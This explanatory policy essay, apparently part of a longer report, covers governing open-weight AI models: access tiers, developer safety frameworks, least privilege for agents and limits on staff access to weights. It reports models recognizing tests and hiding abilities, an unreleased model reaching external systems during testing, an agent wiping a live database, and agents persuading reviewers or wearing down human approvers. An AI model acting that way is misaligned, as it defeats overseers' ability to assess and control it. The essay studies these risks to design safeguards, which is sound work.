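NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence on open models, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access if the added risks substantially outweighed the benefits. It said the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them, and should build that capacity. The evidence would include the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open one. Once an open model has the capability, it is too late to restrict it. NTIA also admitted that evidence strong enough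 to justify restricting a model might appear only after that model had been released, which is close to Barnett's objection to waiting for a clear signal.

US policy has since favored openness more than monitoring. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called on developers to make open models freely available, The Jerusalem Post reported. A year later, the administration shelved the measures against Chinese models, at least temporarily, after technology companies objected. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the framework that followed in August, under which companies may voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Nothing in the framework may be read as restricting open models already published. Officials were still discussing separate measures against Chinese models.

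Reviewing closed models gives the government some of the early warning NTIA wanted, since NTIA considered them a good guide to what open models would soon be able to do. But Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that open models were less than a year behind closed ones, and a warning is useful only if officials have already decided how to respond.

### When the danger is the model itself

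The signatories write about attackers, customers and competitors, but not about a model that acts against its operator's wishes. Considering that danger changes how strong their arguments are.

The argument that open weights help defenders is fairly strong. The intruder at Hugging Face was an autonomous system, and an open model helped people understand what it had done. However, Hugging Face could remove the intruder only from its own machines, while OpenAI held the weights and could stop the models at their source. If the intruder had been a downloaded model running on a stranger's servers, nobody would have had that option.

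Published weights also remain valuable to researchers who study how models deceive or resist correction. Much of that work could start on less capable models, before anyone publishes a model that might escape.

Having many independent providers reduces the risk of a single point of failure, because customers can switch if one has an outage. But more operators also mean more chances for a model to escape, and a widely distributed model is harder to stop.

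Competition has a similar drawback. Four days after the letter on open weights, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed another, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Willison. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research, because they feared what competitive pressure would do as AI sped up its own development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and OpenAI had signed the letter praising competition. The two positions are compatible if companies compete on price and applications, but cheaper copies of the leading models also push their developers to move faster.

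Withholding weights could concentrate power, which is a separate danger from losing control of a model. A government could use an obedient model to seize power, and the people it ruled might be no better off than if it had lost control of the model. This could be the largest drawback of withholding weights. Publishing them is an imperfect remedy, however, because whoever owns the most chips can run the most copies of a published model.

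The arguments from privacy and language still hold almost entirely, but they rarely require the most autonomous models. A clinic that summarizes patient records does not need an agent that can rent servers and work unsupervised for a week. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says that Anthropic has never advocated banning open-weight models as a category, preferring mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models. The letter's signatories and its best-known critic want much the same thing for the great majority of models.

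## The case for matching access to tested capability

One alternative to banning open weights or letting developers publish them freely is to decide access model by model. The developer or an outside body first tests each sufficiently capable model, and the result determines who gets access and in what form. Some models might be safe for anyone to download, while others might be safe only on the developer's servers or too dangerous to offer to customers at all.

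Testing is useful because models differ too much for one rule to suit them all. In the invented example from the first section, withholding a model's weights avoided 3 units of harm on one estimate of the danger and 1.2 units on another, and lost 2 units of benefits either way. Suppose the first estimate is right for one model and the second is right for another. Withholding both models' weights avoids 4.2 units of harm and loses 4 units of benefits, for a net gain of 0.2. Publishing both gains nothing. Withholding only the more dangerous model's weights gains 1 unit, so a test that can tell the two apart is worth having if it uses up less than 0.8 units. The hardest question for this position is whether tests can do that for autonomous models.

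### Anthropic's proposal and its critics

The best-known version is the statement that Dario Amodei published for Anthropic on July 27, 2026. He worries more that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the US has and use them for military superiority or repression, a danger that exists whether or not the weights are public. He also worries that people will use powerful models for attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may make this second kind of danger worse. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

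Amodei wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation to keep authoritarian governments behind. He also wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Whether open models add risk, he writes, "is something that should emerge from testing". He says testing would have to be global to be effective, so China's government would have to take part.

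Techdirt (2026), a technology news site, summed up his position as opposing a ban on open models while wanting to ban the conditions that make good ones possible. It mainly criticized the crackdown on distillation. A test finds dangerous abilities no matter how the model got them, so in Techdirt's view the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. Techdirt accepts that testing matters, but warns that a legal requirement can become an expensive box-checking exercise that only the largest companies can manage. According to Axios, critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, fear regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors.

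Techdirt is right that if models are tested, it does not matter how they acquired their abilities. But Amodei proposes the crackdown mainly to slow China's progress, so the criticism does not show that mandatory testing amounts to a ban. A developer whose model passed could still publish it. The objection about cost is stronger, because an exemption for weak models protects a university lab but not a mid-sized company whose first strong model is just above the threshold. Public funding for the tests would reduce that company's costs.

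Amodei does not say what should happen to an open-weight model that does badly in the tests. Other proposals are more specific about this.

### Green, yellow and red

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which sorts open-weight models into three zones by risk. A green model's risks are broadly acceptable even after other people have modified it, so the developer may publish the weights with ordinary documentation. A yellow model's risks are tolerable only with extra measures, so the developer releases it gradually, limits it to vetted researchers and auditors, or hosts it while deciding whether to publish the weights. A red model poses risks that Concordia AI and Z.AI consider unacceptable, so the developer suspends its release until a new evaluation. If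 a developer learns that a model is red only after publishing the weights, it can no longer suspend the release, and other people have to limit the damage.

A developer chooses the zone by first assessing what a well-resourced user could make the model do by fine-tuning its weights, rather than how the released model behaves. The developer then considers where people might deploy the model, who or what could trigger harm, and how well society could withstand it. No formula combines these factors, so the developer must make an overall judgment. That judgment can change even if the model stays the same. For example, better defenses against hacking make the same model more acceptable.

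The thresholds are lower for open models than for closed ones because the developer keeps no control after release. A published model also reaches everyone at once, from people who copy a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals) to organizations with as many resources as the developer. One skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for people who could not have removed them themselves. Concordia AI and Z.AI do not say how much lower the thresholds should be, so outsiders will struggle to check whether a developer has applied the rule.

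How much testing a model gets depends on its marginal risk. A model that exceeds the best closed ones gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified check. Developers should also test again after a material change to the training data, the tools or the form of release. This rule can only bind the developer, so someone who downloads the weights and changes them has no duty to test.

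Concordia AI and Z.AI give Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, from August 2026, as an example of staged release. Citing the risk that people could use the model's abilities for harm as well as good, Z.AI first had vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then opened hosted access more widely, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. Z.AI had an interest in choosing a flattering example, but the case shows that a commercial developer of open models can delay publishing weights, which gives testers and defenders time.

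Concordia AI and Z.AI leave loss of control off their framework's list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse, yet the red lines they adopt from an earlier framework include it.

### Three tiers and a scale of autonomy

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, give autonomy a much larger role. They want regulators, not developers, to sort AI systems into three tiers. Tier 1 is for learning, and its models are weak enough for open weights and anonymous use. Tier 2 is for research and development, with identity checks and monitoring that increase with capability. Tier 3 is for the most capable systems, which only vetted organizations may use, through supervised and logged interfaces. The public cannot download the weights of Tier 3 systems.

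A regulator rates each system on its capability, its autonomy, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and its declared purpose together with the evidence that it is safe. Each rating points to a tier, and the highest one decides:

Tier = max(capability tier, autonomy tier, consequence tier, usage and safety tier)

A coding agent with ratings of 2, 3, 2 and 2 is therefore in Tier 3. Good results on three counts cannot make up for a bad one, which is sensible if any of them could lead to disaster by itself. The drawback is that a single mistaken rating can lock up a harmless system. For autonomy, Toh and Jain use a scale of five levels:

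| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only responds to direct prompts |
| 1 | Uses tools within a single turn, with human confirmation |
| 2 | Carries out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints |
| 3 | Works for long periods with authority over actions in the outside world |
| 4 | Can obtain resources, start further agents or change its own deployment |

Levels 3 and 4 push a system toward Tier 3 even if its capability alone would put it in Tier 2. Toh and Jain reason that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any misuse or malfunction. For instance, an agent that acts for days without a checkpoint can build on an early mistake before anyone looks at its work.

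However, the scale describes a whole system, not a set of weights. A model that only answers questions is at level 0, but someone who downloads it could connect it to tools and a bank account, and might turn it into a level 4 agent without changing the weights. Before allowing a download, a regulator would therefore have to rate the highest level anyone could reach with the model. Toh and Jain do not spell out such a rule.

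They also put their principle in mathematical form. Let X be the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone). Then

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

where C is capability, A is autonomy, D is the seriousness of the consequences and S stands for usage and demonstrated safety. The limit B must never rise as C, A or D increases, and never fall as the evidence of safety improves. It reaches zero at the highest capability that anyone should build. These conditions fix the direction of the rule but none of its numbers, so two regulators could both follow it and still put the same model in different tiers. Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes and an international standards body to settle the boundaries. They concede that restricting the best models concentrates capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish regardless.

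### Vetting the users

Access can depend on the user as well as the model. Some cybersecurity specialists favor "differential access", which means giving defenders better tools than attackers can get. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities and manage access to riskier ones through identity checks and detailed controls. They would deny access to the riskiest ones by default, with exceptions for a few trusted defenders. A large software supplier might get a tool that a small business does not, because its repairs protect many customers and it can keep the tool more secure. At the extreme, a developer could keep a model to itself and use it to test other organizations' defenses on their behalf.

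In 2026, Anthropic applied something close to denial by default to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. It gave access only to selected partners so that they could use the model for defense before attackers had anything comparable.

Vetting users works better against misuse than against loss of control. A background check can show that a hospital's security team doesn't intend to attack anyone, but not that an agent will stop when told to. For autonomous models, whoever grants access would also need to examine how the user will confine the model, monitor it and shut it down.

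### One model under two schemes

A model might be able to run a software project for a week and rent its own servers, but be no better at hacking or biology than models people can already download. The zones and the tiers would lead to different answers about publishing its weights.

| | Three zones | Three tiers |
|---|---|---|
| What decides? | The worst that someone could do with the modified weights | The highest rating, in this case autonomy |
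| Do similar public models matter? | Yes, they reduce the added risk | No |
| Where does the model go? | Green or yellow, unless it crosses the borrowed red line on loss of control | Tier 3 |
| Can anyone download it? | Yes, immediately or in stages | No |

In Toh and Jain's scheme, the model's ability to obtain resources puts it at level 4, and so very probably in Tier 3, even though it adds little to what hackers can already do. Under the zones, a comparison with existing models would show a small added risk of misuse, and the developer could publish the weights after a period of hosted access, as Z.AI did. Only the red line on loss of control is likely to prevent that, and Concordia AI and Z.AI give no guidance on how publication affects that danger. They say they will add loss of control to their list if evidence emerges that open release makes it worse.

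The two schemes would agree on a model that only answered questions but gave expert help in making a dangerous virus. It would probably be red under one, and its capability and field would put it in Tier 3 under the other. So the schemes differ mainly over autonomy. Toh and Jain's rule handles autonomy better, because an agent that can work for a week and cannot be recalled is a new danger even when its knowledge is not new. But their rule would also withhold a harmless office agent that works for long periods with authority to send emails, so the top levels of the scale need finer divisions.

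### Thresholds in developers' own frameworks

Companies already test their models against their own capability thresholds, and the latest versions of several frameworks cover loss of control. The restrictions tied to these thresholds mostly concern security and internal use, and they seldom settle whether to publish a model's weights.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a capability level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it is so good at understanding its own deployment and getting around basic oversight that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". From then on, Google periodically assesses the risk, including the risk from its own staff's high-risk uses of the model. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the reasoning the model writes out before it acts.

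Two higher levels concern AI research. If a model has substantially accelerated AI progress, Google recommends security level 3 on a scale from the research organization RAND. If a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost, Google recommends level 4. Level 3 may include measures that stop an employee acting alone from accessing the weights, and level 4 may isolate the weights further. Google recommends level 4 because an outsider with such a model, or AI systems themselves, could soon reach much more powerful capabilities.

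However, Google can make an exception and accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks, so even its highest threshold does not rule out publishing them. According to an outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest update is an improvement, but the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

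Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are autonomous and deceptive enough to make serious sabotage plausible. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how developers train and test its successors. A model reaches a second threshold, for automated research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

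At both thresholds, Anthropic thinks every developer should have to make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe. That argument would probably include limits on what the models can access inside the company. For automated research, Anthropic also recommends security at roughly RAND's level 4. But it does not promise to meet these standards alone, arguing that a company that did pause alone might leave the least careful developers to set the pace. This is a retreat from its original commitment, recounted in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It still promises to delay, but only when it clearly leads its competitors with a model that can automate AI research.

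Anthropic's plans against sabotage are also vaguer than its plans against chemical and biological weapons. For weapons, it lists filters on what users can get from the model, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and exemptions for trusted users. For possibly misaligned systems in sensitive settings, it plans to describe their abilities, their tendencies and its own monitoring in regular reports.

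OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a Critical capability also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced Astra, the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The threshold concerns hacking, but a model that meets it also has much of what it would need to escape a badly secured test environment.

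OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers loss of control among other risks. OpenAI assesses the models it releases for these risks and, in some cases, models that only its staff use, if those models might get around oversight.

OpenAI's need for internal rules became obvious in 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal cyber test. OpenAI then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), tightened network access and permissions, and started on a new version of its framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that developers should have to produce structured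 safety documents before continuing any such run on a leading model. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model needed one review before it moved from research to staff use and another before release.

These changes show a gap in proposals that require testing only before release. If a model can cause trouble during training or testing, the developer needs to limit the model's access before any test results are available.

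Meta has published the weights of leading models, and Concordia AI and Z.AI cite its framework as an admission that methods for monitoring open models after release are still underdeveloped. Without such monitoring, a developer is unlikely to find out that its tests were wrong.

### Models that recognize a test

All these schemes need tests that reveal what a model can do. A model that recognizes a test could do badly on purpose and gain more freedom than its real abilities justify. Concordia AI and Z.AI report that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard on sabotage but will not guarantee it, because future models may be better able to "detect and manipulate testing".

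A clean test result is much less informative if even a moderate share of dangerous models hide their abilities. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test passes every safe model and catches 18 of the dangerous ones. Then 82 models pass, and 2 of them (about 2%) are dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognize the test and hide their abilities, the test still catches 9 of the 10 that don't, but 91 models pass and 11 of them (about 12%) are dangerous. A model that passes is now about five times as likely to be dangerous, but the developer sees only that more models have passed.

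Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend that developers try to bring out a model's hidden abilities by fine-tuning it for harmful tasks, editing its weights and examining its internal states, because the model may be capable of worse than ordinary tests show. Open-weight models need this testing anyway, since anyone who downloads them can do the same. These methods give a better estimate of the most harm a model could do, but they cannot guarantee that testers have found every harmful ability.

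A company can also judge a model by its work. For its thresholds on AI research, Google may look at how much its own research has sped up, as well as at test results. It would be hard for a model to hide its ability through months of real work and still be useful to the people using it. But this evidence arrives only after the company has relied on the model for a long time. The method also doesn't help assess autonomous replication, since no responsible company will release a model onto other people's servers to see whether it can keep itself running there.

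Both methods become less reliable as models take over more of the testing. Anthropic recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

If a hosted model shows an ability that the tests missed, the developer can still restrict the model. This is a good reason to host a model and watch it in real use before publishing its weights. But even a long hosted period won't reveal what the model would do after someone has removed its safeguards and given it more tools. A test that finds a dangerous level of autonomy is therefore a strong reason to withhold the weights, while a test that finds none is a much weaker reason to publish them.

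## The case for least privilege

Tests can miss abilities that a model hides, and researchers disagree about which abilities would make a model dangerous. Supporters of least privilege argue that people can limit a model's access without resolving either problem. A company that never gives an agent the password to its payment system doesn't have to predict whether the agent would misuse it. Similarly, an employee who cannot copy a model's weights cannot leak them, whatever the employee intends.

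Stix and colleagues argue this at length for AI systems. They would prefer rules based on a model's abilities and tendencies, but think such rules are not workable yet. Researchers disagree, for instance, about whether a model that obtains its own resources would also have to copy itself before people lost control of it. Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on where people deploy a model, which tools they give it and what they authorize it to do.

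Least privilege still requires some knowledge of the model's abilities. An internet connection is a small risk if the model can barely write a working script, and a large one if it can hack as well as OpenAI's Astra. But people can decide that a scheduling assistant doesn't need a cloud account without knowing the model's goals or exactly when its abilities become dangerous.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar view by drawing on computer security. It describes two lines of defense against a model that knowingly acts against its developer's wishes. The developer first tries to train the model to pursue the intended goals. In case that fails, the developer also treats the model as an untrusted insider, using access controls, logs, audits and alarms for unusual behavior. To test these controls, a team fine-tunes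 or prompts the model to attempt harm and sees how far it gets. Because the test measures the controls, its results are informative even if the model's real intentions are unknown.

### Staff who can reach the weights

Some of a developer's employees can do things that no customer can, which may include copying the weights, training away the model's refusals or switching off a monitor. The AI Standards Lab's catalog *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) lists role-based access control as a way to protect weights. This ties permissions to a job rather than a person, so someone who changes jobs loses the old permissions. The catalog also notes that as more people gain access to the weights, a leak becomes more likely and its source harder to find.

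Shah and colleagues want to reduce the number of people who can access the weights on their own. The practical difficulty is that researchers work with the model all day. Their answer is to build interfaces through which researchers can do ordinary development work without handling the files, and then to make those interfaces very secure. A company might divide the work like this (the roles are illustrative):

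| Role | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Run experiments through an interface | Copy the weights |
| Fine-tuning engineer | Propose a training job and run it once approved | Approve the job |
| Approver | Approve a job for a set number of days | Run the job |
| Auditor | Read the logs | Change the logs or the model |

The division between engineer and approver is an example of separation of duties, the rule that nobody should be able to complete a sensitive action alone. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing their access in a given year, and these chances were independent, the chance of both doing so in the same year would be 1 in a million. The real figure is higher, since one person can persuade the other to help or steal the other's password, but the rule still removes the easiest route to misuse, which is one person using only their own access.

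Approvals should also expire. An engineer who needs to fine-tune a model for a week can have a credential that stops working when the week ends. Without expiry dates, people accumulate permissions as they move between projects, and eventually nobody remembers why someone can modify the company's best model.

Deciding who may fine-tune a model is especially important because checking the training data is unreliable. Shah and colleagues note that harmful training data is harder to detect than a harmful request because there are many more ways to hide an attack in it, and that even data that looks harmless can remove a model's safeguards. They suggest that adding examples of refusals to a customer's data might help. Restricting fine-tuning to a few vetted customers or employees leaves fewer datasets to worry about.

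Logs let a company find out what happened and discourage people who expect to be caught, but they don't stop anyone. They work best when something slows the action down long enough for someone to read them. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the building. A model of 1.5 terabytes, about the size of Kimi K3, takes 20 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second and about two weeks at 10 megabits per second. At the slower speed, backups remain possible and security staff have time to notice an unauthorized copy. The limit has to cover every connection from every place that stores the weights, or someone can copy them over a faster connection.

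Companies had promised little of this in writing by 2025, so outsiders could hardly hold them to it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who would be well placed to check the logs. Measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and most companies described research directions instead. The scores don't measure what companies did in practice, and several companies have since revised their frameworks.

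### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Limits on staff also matter for agents, because an agent that runs under an employee's account can do whatever the employee can do. A company that restricts its researchers' access therefore restricts their agents too, but the agents usually still have far more access than they need. Stix and colleagues propose a series of checks for narrowing this access further, which a power company could apply, for example, to an agent that schedules repairs.

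Stix and colleagues begin with the deployment context, meaning where people use the system and what job they give it. A model that transcribes old documents for an army poses much less danger than one that helps the same army choose targets. The researchers count critical infrastructure, military use and AI research among the high-stakes settings, and they would reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. A power company that wants an agent to schedule repairs should ask whether a malfunction could do severe damage, and whether the surrounding systems are so complex and fast that one failure could set off others before anyone reacts. Scheduling repairs is less dangerous than switching power lines, but a schedule that takes two important lines out of service on the same day could still black out a city. The company should look for such chains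 of failure before it deploys the agent, for instance by having a team try to cause one.

The company next reviews the agent's affordances. It asks whether the job requires each tool or connection, then lists everything the agent could do with each one, including uses nobody has planned. The scheduling agent needs maintenance records and a calendar, but it doesn't need tools for creating cloud accounts or managing passwords. Stix and colleagues single out those tools because an agent could use them to give itself more resources or more authority.

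Permissions then limit what the agent can do with its remaining tools. For example, it might read the calendar and propose entries for a person to confirm. The company has to weigh the time it saves by letting the agent act alone against the oversight it gives up. Permission to run any code on a machine is an extreme case, since the agent could then do a great deal without its user knowing.

At both stages, the company should also consider that a more advanced system might persuade an employee to grant it more permissions. It should repeat the whole exercise at set intervals and whenever the risks change, because a new model may be able to do much more with the same permissions.

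The checks are sensible and require few resources, and network administrators would recognize most of them. Stix and colleagues offer no experiment showing how much the checks reduce the risk. The main argument for them is that an agent cannot use a connection it does not have, which is hard to dispute as long as the agent cannot get past the barrier.

### Who has to set the limits

A model usually reaches its user through several parties, each of which controls only some of the limits on the model. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) address this in the report on AI agents that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The first of the report's ten principles is least privilege. They want an agent's permissions to match its current task and change with it. An agent that has finished editing a file and is now writing a summary should no longer be able to edit. Someone must explicitly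 authorize any additional access.

Companies that build agents should tie permissions to the task instead of to the agent's lasting identity, check each tool call before it runs, and limit how often the agent can call tools. The organization that deploys the agent adapts these limits to its own setting, decides which actions need fresh approval, and makes sure the agent does not control the whole machine it runs on. Cloud platforms provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks. Whoever controls the finished product is responsible for enforcing the isolation.

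Agents also need their own identities. If an agent signs in as the employee who started it, the logs cannot show which of the two deleted a file, and nobody can cancel the agent's access without locking out the employee. The Singapore report favors credentials that expire, that the agent cannot pass on, and that identify both the agent and whoever it acts for.

Official bodies in several countries support least privilege. Singapore's media and technology regulator recommends it, and China's industry ministry tells deployers not to let agents use administrator privileges. Bengio and colleagues call least privilege one of the clearest areas of consensus on managing agents, but as of July 2026 it was not an enforceable rule.

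Agents' default settings vary widely. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs in an isolated environment, with network access off by default and file changes restricted to the current project. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, can run directly on its user's computer with all of the user's permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent controls the computer. Huawei's cloud division warns OpenClaw users not to approve permissions with a single click just to save time.

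### Excess privilege in a simple repair

Excess privilege can be defined as a difference between two lists:

Excess privilege = permissions granted − permissions the task needs

Suppose an online shop's invoice program charges the wrong tax on some orders, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. By default, the agent runs on the engineer's computer with all of the engineer's permissions, as OpenClaw might.

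| | Given by default | Needed for the fix | A mistake could reach, by default | A mistake could reach, after narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Everything the engineer can open | A copy of the invoice program | Other programs and saved passwords | The copy |
| Commands | Any command on the computer | The program's tests | The whole computer | An isolated test environment |
| Network | The internet and internal systems | None | Other companies' servers | Nothing |
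| Orders | The live database | Twenty invented orders | Every customer's records | The invented orders |
| Release | Direct changes to the live shop | A proposal for a person to review | Every invoice | Whatever the reviewer lets through |

The coding agent mentioned earlier wiped a live database in 2025, which an agent with the narrow set of permissions could not have done. The worst it could do by itself is ruin a copy and waste some computing time. Least privilege limits how far a mistake can spread but doesn't improve the agent's work, so the agent could still write a bad fix that looks right, and if the reviewer accepts it, customers will pay the wrong tax.

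Counting the excess permissions would be misleading, since permission to change the live shop matters more than permission to read a hundred harmless files. How long a permission lasts also matters. If the repair takes two hours and the agent's database password stays valid for 90 days, the agent doesn't need it for 2,158 of those 2,160 hours.

The narrow set needs two barriers because running tests means running code that the agent may have written. The Singapore report describes how Anthropic isolated its own coding agent and found that an agent needs restrictions on both files and network. If the network is open, the agent can send out whatever it can read, and if it can edit system files, it may be able to change the settings that block the network.

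### Limits inside the model

Every limit described so far applies to what surrounds the model. The model still uses its full capacity on every request, even a request for a recipe. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) tried to apply least privilege to the model's computation, so that it uses only as much capacity as a request justifies.

A language model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers, called matrices. Rauba and colleagues replace selected matrices with a sum of simple pieces:

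W(g) = piece 1 + piece 2 + ... + piece g

Here g is the privilege level. At the highest level, the model uses all the pieces and works more or less as before. At a lower level, it drops the later pieces and cannot compute results that require them. The value of g limits the rank of the matrix, which is roughly the number of independent patterns the matrix can represent. The weights stay on the server, so the operator can raise the level again for the next request.

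Simply cutting pieces from a finished model wrecks it, so Rauba and colleagues train it further, using both full privilege and a randomly chosen lower level at every step. When the model is in use, one part of the system examines the request, another picks the privilege level, and a third applies it inside the model.

They tested the method on small models with half a billion to a billion weights. One task was to say whether a string of letters contains a shorter string. Averaged over three accuracy targets, Pythia-1B produced these results:

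| How the system chose the level | Accuracy | Average level, out of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest | 100% | 2,048 |
| Always the lowest | 76% | 128 |
| One fixed level, chosen in advance | 92% | 597 |
| Start low, rise step by step if the model is unsure | 89% | 291 |

The step-by-step method used about a seventh of the full level and lost 11 points of accuracy. In another experiment, the researchers lowered the level only in selected parts of Qwen2.5-0.5B. This made the model worse at chemistry, or at chemistry and biology together, with little loss in other subjects.

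They also tested whether the method had removed the ability or only kept it out of the model's output. They told a model to ignore a question about brackets and write a poem about the moon. At high privilege, the model did not answer the question, but a simple program that read its internal activity could still recover the right answer. At privilege levels of 64 or below, the program did little better than guessing. This is good evidence that the method suppresses more than the output, at least on a toy problem.

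Its value against loss of control is much less certain. Llama-3.2-1B scored 96% to 98% on all three of the study's simple tasks at the lowest privilege level, so a low setting does not guarantee a weak model. The step-by-step method raises the level when the model is unsure, so harder tasks get more privilege whether or not anyone has authorized them. A week-long software project would presumably need a high level throughout. Rauba and colleagues concede that clever prompts or further training might bring suppressed abilities back. The method looks more promising for keeping knowledge of viruses out of a customer-service assistant than for restraining a capable agent.

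### Harmless permissions that combine

Checking agents one at a time can miss dangers that arise when they work together. Suppose the shop adds a second agent to review proposed fixes and release the good ones. The repair agent cannot change the live shop, and the review agent cannot write code. But the review agent reads the repair agent's explanation of each fix, so the repair agent may be able to persuade it to release a change. Even though each agent has only the permissions it needs, together they can do what the company wanted to prevent.

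Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, gives a formal way to find such cases. The theory first measures how far apart two permissions are in a company's structure:

distance = sensitivity × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. In Parisel's invented company, finance and engineering both belong to operations, which is at depth 1. With a sensitivity of 1.75, the distance between a permission in finance and one in engineering is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. With the same sensitivity, the distance between two permissions that share only the whole company is 1.75 × 1/2, or about 0.88. An agent whose permissions are far apart can cause trouble across more of the company.

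The theory's next step is to identify influence between agents. One agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The analysis keeps only the links where the permissions involved differ enough to matter. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own permissions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

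A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. No agent's effective autonomy may extend beyond a set distance, the company must have authorized every link, and no combination of agents may get around an approval or connect areas the company wants to keep apart. The central result is that meeting the distance limit does not guarantee the last condition. In Parisel's example, one agent submits evidence to a second, which decides whether to release something to the first. Both have an effective distance of 0.22, well within the limit of 0.5, and the company has authorized the link. The pair still fails the last condition because the agent that would receive the release can influence the decision.

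This is a useful correction to reviewing permissions one at a time, but nobody has yet shown that it works in a real company. It needs an accurate map of every resource, agent and approval, which few large organizations have. It finds only possible combinations, so it could raise many false alarms. It also assigns no distance between reading a file and deleting it. Parisel presents it as an addition to least privilege, which remains necessary.

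Several national cybersecurity agencies worry about the same problem. Their guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, treats failures that spread between agents as a key obstacle to wider use, according to the Singapore report. In the shop's case, the simplest remedy is to keep a person in charge of releases, or at least to require tests that the repair agent cannot edit.

### Unknown needs and hasty approvals

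The definition of excess privilege assumes that someone knows what the task needs. That is nearly true for the tax error but not for "find out why sales fell in March", where the agent learns what it needs as it works. If the company grants too little access, the agent gets stuck, and if it grants too much to be safe, the agent has excess privilege again. Shah and colleagues expected AI systems to do more specialized work than human employees, which would make narrow limits easier to set. That expectation fits an invoice checker better than it fits agents that can now complete a week of varied work.

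Deployers can learn more in advance by studying a model's mistakes. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* proposes that defense and intelligence agencies test a model on questions that resemble its future work and examine the wrong answers. For each wrong answer, they would identify the tools and permissions the model would need to cause harm by acting on that answer, then restrict those while leaving the correct action possible. The paper illustrates this with a question about classifying secret information. The method gives deployers evidence from their own work, but it covers only mistakes that appear in the test, so it would miss those of a model that answers well because it recognizes the test.

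The other way is to start with narrow permissions and let the agent ask for more, but then a person has to decide on each request, often many times a day. Giving 100 requests 30 seconds of thought each takes 50 minutes, and most people will soon approve them without reading. Google DeepMind's work on traps for AI agents, also described in the Singapore report, includes attacks that exploit this by wearing down the person who approves an agent's actions. A persuasive model could also wear that person down without any attacker involved.

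Fewer and better approval requests would help. A company can forbid some actions completely, allow harmless ones without asking, and require approval only for costly or permanent ones. OpenAI has suggested giving users a record of everything an agent did, so they can check its work without approving each step. Checking afterward is enough when a change can be reversed the next day, but not when a payment has already left the bank.

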